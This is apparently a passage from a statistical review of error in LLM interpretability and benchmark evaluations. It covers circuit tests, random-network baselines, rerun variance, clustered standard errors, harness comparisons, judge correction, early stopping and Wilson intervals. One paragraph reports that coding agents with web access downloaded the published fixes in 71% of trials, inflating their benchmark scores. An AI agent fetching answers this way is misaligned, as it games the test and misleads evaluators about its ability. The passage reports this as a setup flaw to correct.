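where each *Q* is the change in the output measure between the two prompts, with either the circuit or the full model. If *Q*_model is 0.50 and *Q*_circuit is 0.40, the unfaithfulness is 0.2. If they are 0.01 and 0.11, it is 10, although the gap between the circuit and the model is 0.1 in both cases. On one agreement prompt, unfaithfulness was 0.267 with 31 connections and rose to around 80 as the circuit grew. Extreme values like this usually occurred where the model's own change was close to zero. The unscaled gap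 showed the opposite pattern and tended to be larger where the model's change was larger. A few huge ratios are therefore poor evidence that a circuit has failed, and they can dominate an average.

Larger samples would help to distinguish error from real variation. If sampling error were the only problem, the overlap between circuits from separate samples would approach 1 as the samples grew. Larger samples would not remove differences between templates or between methods. Several circuits may also explain the behaviour equally well. In that case, even if a selection rule picks the same one every time, it may not be the only mechanism. Méloux and colleagues say that their results are consistent with the existence of several such circuits but do not prove it.

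All these experiments use already trained models, so they leave out variation between training runs. In *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, Trott (2025) compared models that differed only in their random seed and found that attention heads attending to the previous word or word fragment emerged at similar times but varied more in their position.

### Using the bootstrap to choose connections

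Resampling can also help researchers decide which connections to keep. Nikankin and colleagues computed EAP-IG scores on ten samples of prompts. In GPT-2 small on IOI, 9.1% of connections had positive scores in some samples and negative scores in others. In Qwen-2.5 on multiple-choice questions, 6.5% did. The sign matters because a positive score means the connection helps the model with the task. The researchers therefore redrew the dataset ten times, computed an interval for each connection and kept only those whose interval was entirely on one side of a threshold.

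Their interval is the mean of the ten bootstrap scores plus or minus 1.96*s*/√10, where *s* is the standard deviation of those scores. This interval is too narrow because it reflects the Monte Carlo error in the bootstrap average rather than the sampling error in the score. The standard deviation across bootstrap datasets already estimates the standard error, so dividing it by √10 makes the interval less than a third as wide as it should be. A nominal 95% interval calculated this way would contain the true average only about 45% of the time. Using 1,000 redrawn datasets instead of ten would make the interval another ten times narrower, even with no new prompts.

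The filter may still be useful as a rule of thumb. On the validation data, it improved scores for all six combinations of model and task on a measure that rewards connections for helping performance. But it worsened scores for four of the six on a measure of how closely the circuit matches the full model. For Qwen-2.5 on IOI, the mismatch rose from 0.025 to 0.285. One likely reason is that a connection with a small or uncertain average effect can still be part of what the model does. When Nikankin and colleagues combined the filter with a better search algorithm and tested it on new data, it beat the usual method on the performance measure in four of six cases. They give no error bars for these comparisons, so some of the smaller gains could be noise.

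### Testing a circuit that someone has already found

A different question is whether a particular circuit does what its discoverers say it does. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, devised three strict tests:

- Equivalence: on a random prompt, the circuit and the full model should be about equally likely to do better than the other.
- Independence: once the circuit has been removed, the performance of what remains should be unrelated to the full model's performance.
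- Minimality: removing any connection from the circuit should matter more than removing a connection that the researchers have added at random.

They applied the tests to six published circuits. The two synthetic circuits, in models that researchers had built to run a known program, passed all three tests. The other four came from trained models. A circuit for continuing repeated text passed the independence and minimality tests, and one for completing Python documentation passed only minimality. The circuits for IOI and Greater-Than failed all three. Removing about 20% of the connections in the IOI circuit, or about 50% of those in the Greater-Than circuit, had little effect on how well the circuit matched the model.

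In all three tests, a circuit passes unless there is enough evidence of a defect, so too little data makes passing easier. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they did not study how often the equivalence and independence tests miss a real defect. With enough prompts, however, the tests may reject almost any circuit from a trained model, since few will match the ideal exactly. The equivalence test reduces this problem by allowing the chance of outperforming to be anywhere from 40% to 60%.

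A more flexible test compares how well the circuit and random circuits match the model. Shi and colleagues drew 100 random circuits and tested whether the published circuit would beat at least 90% of all such circuits. To pass at the usual 5% level, it has to beat at least 96 of the 100, because a circuit that beats exactly 90% in the long run has a 5.8% chance of beating 95 or more. The IOI and Greater-Than circuits passed even against random circuits with 90% of the model's connections, so they are far from arbitrary, although they fail the strict tests.

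Removing a circuit gave less clear results. When the researchers replaced activations with values from a similar prompt, removing the published circuits for IOI and Greater-Than did more damage than removing all the model's connections. This did not happen when they set activations to zero. Shi and colleagues conclude that the damage from removing a circuit is not enough to judge it.

These tests evaluate a fixed circuit, so they don't measure the error introduced in finding it. A circuit could pass every test even if a second dataset would have led to a different circuit that also passed. Researchers also need to test the circuit on prompts they did not use to find it, or the results will tend to make it look better than it is.

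### Comparisons with random networks

Stability across samples doesn't show that an explanation describes anything the model has learned. In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found places in its brain where the signal predicted emotional situations, because it ran many tests without correcting for their number. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a position paper by Méloux, Dirupo, Portet and Peyrard, argues that interpretability has a similar problem because many of its methods produce plausible explanations even for networks with random weights.

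The paper recommends running the same analysis on randomised versions of the network. If *B* is the number of random networks and *k* is the number that score at least as well as the trained one, the p-value is

(*k* + 1)/(*B* + 1)

With 20 random networks, the lowest possible p-value is 1/21, or 0.048, so 20 are just enough for a result at the 5% level. With 100, the trained network has to beat at least 96 of them to reach that level.

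In one experiment, researchers trained probes, simple classifiers that predict a property from a model's activations, to tell positive from negative film reviews. The activations came from BERT, an early language model. With 1,000 sentences, probes on every layer did much better than random guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on 100 randomised copies of BERT. A random network still passes on information about which words are in the sentence, and a probe can use that to guess the sentiment. In a test on parts of speech, only probes on the middle layers did significantly better than those on the random networks.

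The probes in the film review experiment really were better than guessing, and more sentences would have confirmed it, so sampling error does not explain the result. It would still be a mistake to conclude that training created the information the probes used. The comparison with random networks does not prove that training added nothing, however, because the advantage over those networks grew in the later layers and the lack of a significant difference may partly reflect limited data.

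The choice of random network also affects what the comparison tests. Randomising all the weights tests whether training made a difference, while randomising one block tests whether that part of the network matters. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also recommends reporting a set of explanations when several fit equally well, because a smaller standard error or a better random baseline would not distinguish between them.

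### Scores for automated explanations

Language models can label a network's internal parts much faster than people. Recent work mostly labels features found by a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites each of a model's activations as a combination of a few features from a large set. A language model reads text excerpts that activate a feature and writes an explanation. Another language model scores the explanation by using it to predict how the feature behaves on other text.

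van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, measured how much these scores depend on arbitrary choices. They studied roughly 250 features in each of two language models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B, and varied one part of the procedure at a time. For each part, they computed the intraclass correlation, the share of the variance in scores that comes from lasting differences between features. A value of 1 means that the features' scores never change, while a value near 0 means that almost all of the variation is within features. The estimate can fall slightly below 0 by chance.

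Each column is a different scoring method. Simulation predicts how strongly a feature activates on each word or word fragment, and detection predicts which passages activate it. Fuzzing checks whether the marked words fit the explanation, and purity measures whether strong activations occur only with the described concept. Each cell gives Pythia first and Apertus second.

| What varied | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
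|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random draw of excerpts | −0.02, −0.05 | 0.18, 0.07 | 0.35, 0.16 | −0.01, −0.08 |
| Text collection | 0.03, 0.16 | 0.15, 0.41 | 0.08, 0.02 | 0.12, 0.11 |
| Model writing the explanation | 0.57, 0.44 | 0.75, 0.85 | 0.30, 0.13 | 0.48, 0.29 |
| Wording of the explanation | 0.86, 0.93 | 0.82, 0.93 | 0.24, 0.27 | 0.65, 0.85 |

Except for fuzzing, the scores were fairly robust to rewording, but they depended heavily on which excerpts the procedure drew. For simulation, detection and purity, the ten highest-scoring features from one draw overlapped with the ten from another about as much as chance would predict, or less. A researcher who picks the best-explained features from a single draw is therefore picking largely at random.

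The effect of changing the text collection is harder to interpret, because a feature that responds to programming terms may correctly get different scores on computer code and on Wikipedia. A real difference is less plausible between the Pile and C4, two collections of general text, but the top ten features by simulation score overlapped less than expected by chance between those as well.

Averaging more draws would reduce the error for some scores. If one draw has an intraclass correlation of *r*, the average of *m* independent draws has a correlation of *mr*/(1 + (*m* − 1)*r*). For detection on Pythia, five draws would raise the correlation from 0.18 to just over 0.5, the minimum that van der Ben and colleagues recommend. Reaching that minimum on Apertus would take about 14 draws. For simulation and purity, the estimates are so close to zero that averaging a practical number of draws might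 not help.

Average scores over many features were more stable. Mean detection on Pythia ranged only from 0.655 to 0.688 across the four text collections, though mean simulation ranged from 0.567 to 0.705. The paper's main conclusion is that comparisons between autoencoder designs are unreliable because choices in the procedure account for more variance than the design does. On Pythia, the random draw caused 59% of the variance in simulation scores, and the design less than 7%. But much of the noise from random draws should cancel when researchers average over 250 features. The largest difference between two designs was 0.44 standard deviations. With 250 features per design, the standard error of such a difference is about 0.09, so sampling noise alone is unlikely to explain it.

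Changing the text collection or explaining model is a greater threat to comparisons between designs, because it can shift the scores of many features in the same direction, and averaging over features does not remove that shift. Two papers that use different collections can therefore report different results for the same design even if both have small standard errors. Using the same collection and models for every design within one paper removes much of the problem, but the ranking of the designs may still depend on which collection and models were chosen. The two designs that differed by 0.44 on simulation differed by only 0.01 on fuzzing.

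Van der Ben and colleagues ask researchers to report the text collection, how they selected excerpts, the number of draws, the explaining model and at least one measure of stability. Comparing the wording of explanations is not a substitute, since explanations remained similar even when their scores changed substantially. The study used one scoring model and one layer of each language model, so it does not measure how results vary with those choices.

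## Repeated runs of behavioural evaluations

Running the same model on the same questions again reduces Monte Carlo error but not question-sampling error. The relative size of these errors determines whether it is better to add runs or questions.

### Differences between questions and randomness in answers

Miller writes a model's score on one question as *x* + *ε*. Here *x* is the average score the model would get on that question over unlimited attempts, and *ε* is the amount by which a particular attempt differs from it. On any given question *ε* averages zero, so it is uncorrelated with *x* and the two variances add. Averaging *K* attempts per question divides the variance of *ε* by *K* but does nothing to *x*. With *n* randomly drawn questions, the variance of the overall score is

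(Var(*x*) + E[*σ*²]/*K*)/*n*

where *σ*² is the variance of *ε* on one question and E[*σ*²] is its average over questions.

Miller's example assumes that *x*, the chance of answering a question correctly, is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, so Var(*x*) is 1/12. For a given question, a single right-or-wrong answer has variance *x*(1 − *x*), which averages 1/6 across questions. With one answer per question, the total variance is 1/12 + 1/6, or 1/4. Averaging two answers per question halves the second term, so the total falls by a third to 1/6. The standard errors below are for a test of 200 such questions.

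| Answers per question | Reduction in variance | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | 3.5 |
| 2 | 33% | 2.9 |
| 4 | 50% | 2.5 |
| 6 | 56% | 2.4 |
| Unlimited | 67% | 2.0 |

Collecting more answers to the same questions cannot cut the variance by more than two thirds, because the 1/12 from the choice of questions remains. Adding another 200 questions with one answer each would bring the standard error to 2.5 points with 400 answers in total. Rerunning the original 200 questions takes 800 answers to reach the same standard error, so reruns make sense when good questions are scarce.

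To get a valid standard error from repeated answers, the evaluator averages the *K* scores on each question, takes the standard deviation of those averages across the *n* questions and divides by √*n*. The result includes both the variance between questions and the variance between answers to the same question. Two runs are enough to estimate the size of each. If the model passes a question with probability *x*, two attempts disagree with probability 2*x*(1 − *x*), which is twice the variance of a single pass-or-fail score. Half the share of questions whose outcome changes between runs is therefore an estimate of E[*σ*²], the average variance between answers to the same question.

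Sometimes the evaluator can remove the randomness in answers without any reruns. If a multiple-choice test asks for the answer in the first word, with no reasoning beforehand, the evaluator can use the model's probability for the correct option as the score. That probability is *x*, so in the example a single pass gives the full two-thirds reduction.

Miller advises against reducing variance by lowering the temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words. At temperature zero a model always gives its most likely answer, so on a true-or-false test every question with *x* above 0.5 becomes a certain pass and every question below becomes a certain fail. In the uniform example, Var(*x*) rises from 1/12 to 1/4. The total variance is the same as with one random answer per question, but reruns can no longer reduce it. Lowering the temperature can also shift the score.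 If *x* is spread evenly between 1/3 and 1, the average is 67% at the normal temperature and 75% at zero, so the evaluator has measured a different quantity.

Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, found a much larger shift. They tested agents, which are models that work through a task in many steps using tools, on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems. With a simple set of tools, the model DeepSWE-preview solved 31.4% of the problems at temperature 1.0 and 20.4% at temperature zero. The standard deviation between runs was 1.0 percentage point at both settings, so the lower temperature did not make the results more repeatable. Even at temperature zero, rounding in parallel computation and the way servers group requests can change a word, and in a long task one changed word can lead to a different solution.

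### Grouped questions and paired models

Miller's formula assumes independent questions, but many benchmarks contain groups of related ones. DROP asks several questions about each passage of text, and MGSM contains 250 mathematics problems in ten languages each. A model that misreads a passage may get every question on it wrong. A clustered standard error allows for this by adding up the deviations from the average score within each group before squaring them:

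SE = (1/*n*) √(Σ₍groups₎ (Σ₍questions in group₎ (*s* − *s̄*))²)

If the average score is 80% and a model answers all ten questions on one passage correctly, each answer deviates from the average by 0.2. The ordinary standard error formula squares the deviations before summing them, which adds 10 × 0.2² = 0.4, while the clustered formula sums the passage's deviations before squaring, which adds (10 × 0.2)² = 4. A passage with eight right answers and two wrong ones adds nothing to the clustered sum, because its deviations cancel. Clustering can therefore lower the standard error if groups typically score close to the average, but models usually get related questions right or wrong together, which raises it.

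Miller computed both versions for Anthropic models:

| Benchmark | Questions | Groups | Ordinary SE (points) | Clustered SE (points) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 9,622 | 588 | 0.44 | 1.34 | 3.05 |
| RACE-H | 3,498 | 1,045 | 0.46 | 0.51 | 1.10 |
| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 | 0.86 | 1.62 | 1.88 |

The square of the ratio is the design effect, the factor by which grouping multiplies the variance. For DROP it is about 9.3, so the 9,622 questions give about as much precision as 1,030 independent ones. MGSM's 2,500 questions give about as much as 710. An evaluator who wants a more precise score on either benchmark should add new passages or problems before writing more questions on the old ones.

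Comparing two models on the same questions has the opposite effect, because some of the error cancels. Both models tend to do badly if the sample happens to contain hard questions, so the difference between them varies less than two separate scores would suggest. The evaluator subtracts one model's score from the other's on every question and computes the standard error of those differences. In terms of the two separate standard errors and the correlation *r* between the models' question scores, it is

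√(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2*r* SE_A SE_B)

In the earlier system-card example, an old model failed 30 of 1,000 prompts and a new one failed 20 of a different 1,000. The one-point difference had a standard error of 0.7 points, and its interval included zero. If both models had instead answered the same 1,000 prompts and shared 15 failures, the old model alone would have failed another 15 and the new one alone another five. The standard error would fall to 0.45 points and the 95% interval for the decrease in failure rate would run from 0.1 to 1.9 points, so the same two failure rates would be fair evidence of an improvement.

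With equal standard errors and a correlation of 0.5, pairing halves the variance. Miller's worked example puts the reduction at a third, and this arithmetic error carries over into a calculation of how many questions a benchmark needs. On Miller's stated assumptions, and with no randomness in the answers, a test needs 727 questions, not 969, to have an 80% chance of detecting a three-point difference at the 5% significance level. Randomness in the answers raises the requirement far more than the error does. If it is as large as in the uniform example, the test needs about 3,600 questions with one answer per question from each model, or about 1,000 with ten. Miller's advice that new benchmarks should have at least 1,000 questions is therefore reasonable, though on the low side for a single run.

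### How much agents vary between runs

Bjarnason and colleagues ran each of 12 combinations of model, tools and temperature ten times, for a total of 60,000 attempts. The best and worst of the ten runs differed by between 2.2 and 6.0 points, depending on the combination. This range grows with the number of runs (ten draws from a normal distribution typically span about three standard deviations), so the standard deviation, which was often around 1.5 points, is a better guide to the error in one run. With a standard deviation of 1.5 points, two runs of an unchanged agent would differ by two points or more about a third of the time, so a two-point gain between single runs is weak evidence of progress.

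Miller's split can be used to estimate how much reruns could help here. Qwen3-32B with the more elaborate set of tools solved 23.9% of the problems, with a standard deviation between runs of 1.4 points. A single run on 500 independent problems has a total standard error of about 1.9 points at that rate, so randomness in the attempts accounts for roughly half of the variance. Devstral-2, a stronger model, solved 63.5% with a standard deviation of 1.1 points, and randomness in its attempts accounts for about a quarter. Unlimited reruns would reduce Devstral-2's standard error only from 2.2 points to about 1.9. These shares are rough because a standard deviation estimated from ten runs is uncertain by about a quarter.

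Repeated runs can also measure how often a model succeeds at least once, or every time, over several attempts, which a single run cannot. With the elaborate tools, DeepSWE-preview solved 34.4% of problems per attempt, but it solved 52.9% at least once in five attempts and only 15.5% in all five. Someone who can check the results and retry would care about the 52.9%, while someone who needs the agent to work every time would care about the 15.5%. For a harmful behaviour, the estimand that matters may be the chance that it occurs at least once in many attempts.

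A benchmark's overall score can stay nearly the same across runs while results on individual tasks change. *AgentLens* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, tested the model GLM-5.1 five times. The overall quality index had a mean of 67.28 out of 100 and a standard deviation of only 0.94, yet 16 of the 32 scenarios passed the formal checks in some runs and failed them in others. These changes largely cancelled out in the average. Five runs also give only a rough estimate of the standard deviation. If the scores are normally distributed, its 95% interval runs from about 0.6 to 2.7.

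*SaaS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on business software, reports a more extreme case, in which a Qwen model scored 0.80 in one run of an expense-reimbursement task and 0.10 in another. One attempt is therefore a poor measure of how well an agent does that task, though scores for the whole benchmark may be more stable.

### Reruns as a yardstick for other changes

A coding agent consists of a model and a harness, the software that gives the model instructions and tools and controls how much of the conversation is kept. Developers often credit a new harness with a gain of a few points. In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) tested whether switching harnesses changes results more than rerunning the same one. They ran seven models in three harnesses (Claude Code, mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode) on the 45 hardest problems of SWE-bench Verified. Switching harnesses and rerunning the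 same one each changed the outcome of a median of 13% of the problems.

Their results for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on 150 data-analysis tasks illustrate why the rerun is necessary:

| Harness | First run | Second run | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 74.0% | 74.7% | 74.3% |
| mini-SWE-agent | 72.0% | 76.0% | 74.0% |
| OpenCode | 71.3% | 75.3% | 73.3% |

From the first runs alone, Claude Code seems to lead OpenCode by almost three points, but in the second runs it comes last. The three harnesses' averages are within one point of each other, while the scores of two harnesses changed by four points between runs.

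Some differences were too large to be explained by randomness between runs. On the 45 hard problems, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash solved 27 in both runs with OpenCode but 21 and 20 with mini-SWE-agent, a gap of 14 points. If 13% of outcomes change between reruns, the standard error of that gap from randomness in the attempts is about 3.8 points, so chance is an unlikely cause even though this was the largest of 21 comparisons. With a different model, Qwen3.8-27B, on 445 other problems, OpenCode scored eight to nine points below the other harnesses, and the deficit was associated with answers being cut off at the length limit. The choice of harness can evidently affect scores, but a result from one model can't be assumed to hold for another.

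A result that shows no clear difference also needs an error bar. Arjmandi (2026), in *Harness or Model?*, ran Claude Opus 4.8 on the same 80 private tasks in two harnesses. It solved 48.8% in the model developer's harness and 50.0% in a neutral one, and the 95% interval for the difference runs from −10.0 to +7.5 points, which is compatible with no effect or a large one. The developer's harness was 9.0 points worse on 61 repository tasks and 23.7 points better on 19 contest tasks. However, Arjmandi chose this division after seeing the data and says that it needs a new experiment. In Liu and Han's larger set, Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent differed by 0.2 points averaged over four models. The 90% interval, from −0.9 to +1.2, rules out an average difference of more than about a point in either direction for those models.

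Liu and Han estimate that 445 tasks are enough to detect a difference of about five percentage points 80% of the time. Miller's formula gives nearly the same answer. If 13% of outcomes differ between two runs, the detectable difference is 2.8 × √(0.13/445), or 4.8 points. An evaluation with 45 tasks misses a 12-point difference about half the time.

### Hardware and network settings

Agents run programs while they work, so their scores also depend on the computer they use. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) reports that scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, differed by 6 percentage points between the setups with the most and the fewest computing resources (*p* < 0.01). The top models on agentic coding leaderboards are often only a few points apart.

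Anthropic compared six resource configurations. According to ZenML's summary of the experiments, *Infrastructure Noise in Agentic Coding Evaluations* (2026), allowing up to three times the specified resources mainly prevented spurious failures, such as those caused by an unstable environment. Beyond that, the extra resources helped agents solve problems they could not solve before. Only the spurious failures are measurement errors in the usual sense. A model with more memory can do more, so scores from a small and a large machine estimate different things, and a comparison between models has to use the same machine for each.

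Repeating a run on the same machine would reveal little about how resource limits affect scores, because every repetition has the same limits. The maintainers of Terminal-Bench followed Anthropic's method when they set the resources for version 4.0. They ran the tasks with far more resources than needed, then chose settings that did not affect the final scores. Version 4.0 has fewer timeouts and errors than version 3.0.

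A faulty setup can distort scores by far more than 6 points. In Liu and Han's early runs, agents had access to the web and downloaded the published fix for the problem in 71% of the trials with DeepSeek and Qwen models. Repeating the runs with the same setup would have reproduced the inflated scores. Liu and Han discarded those runs and blocked network access to everything except the model.

### Correcting a judge's errors

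An LLM judge introduces another error that reruns leave in place. In the earlier example, a judge with a sensitivity *q*₁ of 90% (the share of failures it catches) and a specificity *q*₀ of 95% (the share of acceptable answers it passes) turned a true failure rate of 3% into a measured rate of about 7.6%. Lee and colleagues reverse the calculation. If *p̂* is the measured rate, the corrected rate is

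*θ̂* = (*p̂* + *q*₀ − 1)/(*q*₀ + *q*₁ − 1)

In the example, the formula gives (0.0755 + 0.95 − 1)/0.85 = 3.0%. The formula requires a judge that does better than chance, and its result can be negative if the judge happens to flag a smaller share of answers than its false-alarm rate. Lee and colleagues cut their interval off at zero in that case.

If the human-labelled calibration set behind *q*₀ and *q*₁ contains *m*₁ failures and *m*₀ acceptable answers, the variance of the corrected rate is approximately

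[*p̂*(1 − *p̂*)/*n* + (1 − *θ̂*)²*q*₀(1 − *q*₀)/*m*₀ + *θ̂*²*q*₁(1 − *q*₁)/*m*₁]/(*q*₀ + *q*₁ − 1)²

The first term comes from the *n* answers under test and the other two from the calibration set. Suppose the judge grades 10,000 answers and the calibration set contains 400 acceptable answers and 100 failures. The standard error is 1.3 percentage points, so the 95% interval runs from about 0.5% to 5.5%. An evaluator who treated *q*₀ and *q*₁ as known would report a standard error of 0.3 points and an interval a quarter as wide. Grading a million more answers would hardly narrow the correct interval, because nearly all of the uncertainty comes from estimating the judge's false-alarm rate.

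Lee and colleagues use a small pilot to decide which kind of answer to label next. When failures are rare, most labels should go to acceptable answers. In the example, the best division of 500 labels is about 480 for acceptable answers and 20 for failures, which lowers the standard error only to 1.2 points.

Labelling 500 randomly chosen answers by hand and ignoring the judge would instead give a standard error of 0.76 points. Using the judge's verdicts as a control variate, as described earlier, would reduce it to about 0.64. The correction is therefore a poor use of new labels for a rare failure and a judge like this one. Lee and colleagues also find that their estimator beats human labels alone only for some combinations of failure rate and judge accuracy. The correction is more useful when the labels already exist, especially if the calibration set contains a different share of failures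 from the test. A set in which half the answers are failures can still correct a test in which 3% are, provided the judge's false-positive and false-negative rates are the same in both. Fiedler's warning about sharing one calibration between models applies here, because one model's failures may be harder for a judge to detect than another's.

### Disagreement between judges

Without human labels, evaluators can at least measure how much a score depends on the choice of judge. In *CyclicJudge*, Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues (2026) had five language models grade one another and themselves on MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-part questions with scores from 1 to 10. With one answer per question and one judge, fixed differences between judges accounted for more than 94% of the variance in a model's benchmark score. For GPT-5.2, the judges' average scores had a standard deviation of about 0.58 points,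 compared with about 0.13 for the combined noise from questions, answers and individual gradings.

The ordinary error bar does not include variation due to the choice of judge. Qwen 2.5 7B scored 8.02 ± 0.15 when it judged itself and 5.99 ± 0.23 when Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the judge. Adding more questions would narrow both intervals but would not reconcile the two scores.

A judge that is equally strict with every model does not change their ranking, so the 94% overstates the problem for comparisons. On MindEval, a test of mental-health support, differences between judges were also the largest source of variance, but four of the five judges ranked the models in the same order. MT-Bench rankings were less stable. When a randomly chosen judge graded five answers to each question, the top model differed from the whole panel's choice in 51% of 5,000 resamples, partly because the leading models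 were nearly tied. Averaged across the five judges, Gemini 3 Flash scored about 8.75 and GPT-5.2 about 8.72.

Zhu and colleagues propose having the judges take turns, so that each grades the same number of answers. The judges' average differences from the panel then cancel, with only one judgement per answer. With the same total number of judgements, the top model changed in 20% of resamples, compared with 27% when all five judges graded each answer and 33% with a randomly chosen judge each time. Taking turns lets five judgements cover five answers instead of one. The method brings the score closer to the panel's average, but it would not correct a bias that all five judges share, such as overrating long answers.

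### Deciding when to stop

Most evaluations run every question a fixed number of times, even after the result has become precise. *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) describes optstop, a tool from the UK AI Security Institute that checks the precision as results come in. It fits a statistical model in which questions differ in difficulty and computes a credible interval, a range that contains the true rate with a stated probability (97% by default), given that model and the data. The tool stops repeating a question when the interval for that question is narrow enough, and stops testing an AI model on a task when the interval for the whole task is narrow enough. As a fallback, it ends the test if the interval has stopped shrinking noticeably.

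Pilditch tested the tool on nine evaluations, each with about 200 questions run ten times, or about 2,000 trials per evaluation. The evaluations ran to the end while the tool recorded when it would have stopped them. Stopping early would have removed between 57% and 97% of the trials and changed the results by an average of 0.006, and at most 0.022, on a scale from 0 to 1.

These savings depend on the full run having ten answers to each question. Miller's split implies that many of the later answers add little, and Pilditch expects smaller savings from designs with fewer trials. An evaluation can also stop before it reaches the target precision, which was an interval 5 points wide. In the test on difficult science questions, GPT-4o scored about 50%, and the tool removed at least 59% of the trials. Even if the remaining 800 or so trials had been independent, a 97% interval would have been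 nearly 8 points wide, so the fallback rule presumably ended the test. A report should therefore state the interval width reached. Comparing the results with the full run also cannot show whether the intervals contain the true value. In a separate simulation, intervals with a nominal 94% level contained it only about 80% of the time.

Stopping an evaluation early can bias the reported failure rate if the decision to stop depends on the results. Suppose a model's true failure rate is 5%. An evaluator tests 100 prompts, stops if no more than three fail, and otherwise tests another 100 and reports the rate over all 200. The evaluator stops early 26% of the time, and the average reported rate in those cases is 2.4%. Over all cases, the average is 4.7%. It falls below 5% because the second batch dilutes an unusually high rate in the first, while the evaluator reports an unusually low one unchanged.

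Frequent checking also makes ordinary intervals unreliable. If a model's failure rate is exactly at the permitted limit, a 95% interval from one large sample will lie below the limit 2.5% of the time. An evaluator who checks at ten equally spaced points, and stops as soon as the interval is below the limit, will wrongly pass the model about 10% of the time. Widening the interval from 1.96 to 2.56 standard errors on each side would reduce this to about 2.5%, but only if the evaluator fixes the number of checks in advance.

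Pilditch defends the Bayesian approach by arguing, correctly, that a credible interval depends only on the data and the prior assumptions, whatever the stopping rule. But the stopping rule can still affect how often the interval contains a particular true failure rate. An evaluator who stops when the results look good will report a low failure rate too often for a model whose true rate is at the limit. Stopping once the interval is narrow enough is safer because a narrow interval can fall around a low or a high failure rate.

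For pass-or-fail outcomes, however, the width depends partly on the result. A run with no failures yet looks very precise, so even a rule based on width tends to stop too soon after a lucky start. To counter this, optstop multiplies the width by five when the measured rate is below 1%. It makes no such adjustment near 100%, so an evaluator looking for rare failures should record a failure as 1 and an acceptable answer as 0. With the opposite coding, a model that behaves well 99.5% of the time would get no extra trials.

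## Whether intervals hold when samples are small or failures are rare

The usual 95% interval, 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate, assumes that repeated estimates would follow a normal distribution and uses the sample itself to estimate the standard error. Both steps are unreliable when there are few failures. A sample that happens to contain too few failures gives a rate that is too low and a standard error that is too small, so the interval is too narrow and more likely to miss the true rate.

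### Coverage in simulated evaluations

The central limit theorem (CLT) justifies the normal interval for large samples. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) used simulated data to test how well intervals hold for smaller samples. They drew 100 true success rates evenly between 0 and 1. For each rate, they generated 200 datasets at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions), for a total of 80,000. They computed several kinds of interval for every dataset and counted how many contained the true rate.

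With 100 questions, the normal interval's coverage was 92.5% instead of 95%, and with fewer questions it was worse. The bootstrap also fell short. Coverage was close to 95% at every sample size for the Wilson interval and for a Bayesian interval that starts by treating all success rates as equally likely. The Clopper–Pearson interval, which guarantees at least 95% coverage, was wider than necessary.

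The simulation favours the Bayesian interval. This interval assumes that true rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the researchers drew them that way, so its average coverage had to be right. When they drew the rates differently, the Bayesian interval generally still did at least as well as the normal interval. The Wilson interval doesn't assume how true rates are spread, so its good result is stronger evidence.

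The Wilson interval also performed well in other simulations. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) compared methods on pass-or-fail scores with between 15 and 100 observations. Overall coverage was 95.3% for Wilson, 83.7% for the t-interval (a slightly wider version of the normal interval) and 82.5% for the bootstrap. In the worst setting, the t-interval and the bootstrap contained the true value only 16.6% of the time, compared with 90.8% for Wilson. The Wilson intervals were on average only 2% wider than the t-intervals, so their higher coverage came mostly from their position rather than their width.

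Average coverage also hides poor coverage when failures are rare, which is the case that matters most for safety. When true rates are spread evenly, only one simulated model in 20 has a failure rate below 5%. Suppose a model fails 1% of the time and an evaluator tests it on 100 prompts. The evaluator has a 37% chance of seeing no failures, in which case the normal interval runs from 0% to 0% and misses the true rate. Coverage at this failure rate is therefore only about 63%.

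### Five intervals for one small dataset

The Wilson interval contains every rate *p* for which the observed rate *p̂* is within 1.96 standard errors, with the standard error calculated from *p* instead of *p̂*. Solving for *p* gives a quadratic equation, whose two solutions are the ends of the interval:

(*p̂* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p̂*(1 − *p̂*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²))/(1 + *z*²/*n*)

Here *n* is the number of trials and *z* is 1.96. The square root is never zero, so the interval cannot collapse.

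Clopper–Pearson uses exact probabilities. The upper end of its 95% interval is the failure rate at which a test would have a 2.5% chance of producing the observed number of failures or fewer, and the lower end is the rate at which it would have a 2.5% chance of producing that number or more. The Bayesian method combines the data with a prior, a distribution describing beliefs about the rate before the test. With a uniform prior and *k* failures in *n* trials, the updated distribution is Beta(*k* + 1, *n* − *k* + 1), and the interval is its middle 95%.

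The table shows each method applied to a test of 20 prompts, the size of one tool-use benchmark on which Bowyer and colleagues saw normal intervals shrink to zero width or extend beyond the possible range. The last column gives each method's exact coverage when a model with a 1% failure rate is tested on 100 prompts.

| Method | 1 failure in 20 | No failures in 20 | Coverage (1% rate, 100 prompts) |
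|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | −4.6% to 14.6% | 0% to 0% | 63% |
| Bootstrap | 0% to 15% | 0% to 0% | 63% |
| Wilson | 0.9% to 23.6% | 0% to 16.1% | 92% |
| Clopper–Pearson | 0.1% to 24.9% | 0% to 16.8% | 98% |
| Bayesian, even prior | 1.2% to 23.8% | 0.1% to 16.1% | 92% |

The bootstrap fails for the same reason as the normal interval. However many times a computer redraws 20 passes, it never draws a failure.

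The methods also err in different directions. In the last column, nearly all of the normal interval's misses put the failure rate at zero, which makes the model look safer than it is. The Wilson and Bayesian intervals miss only when the test contains three or more failures, and they then put the rate slightly too high.

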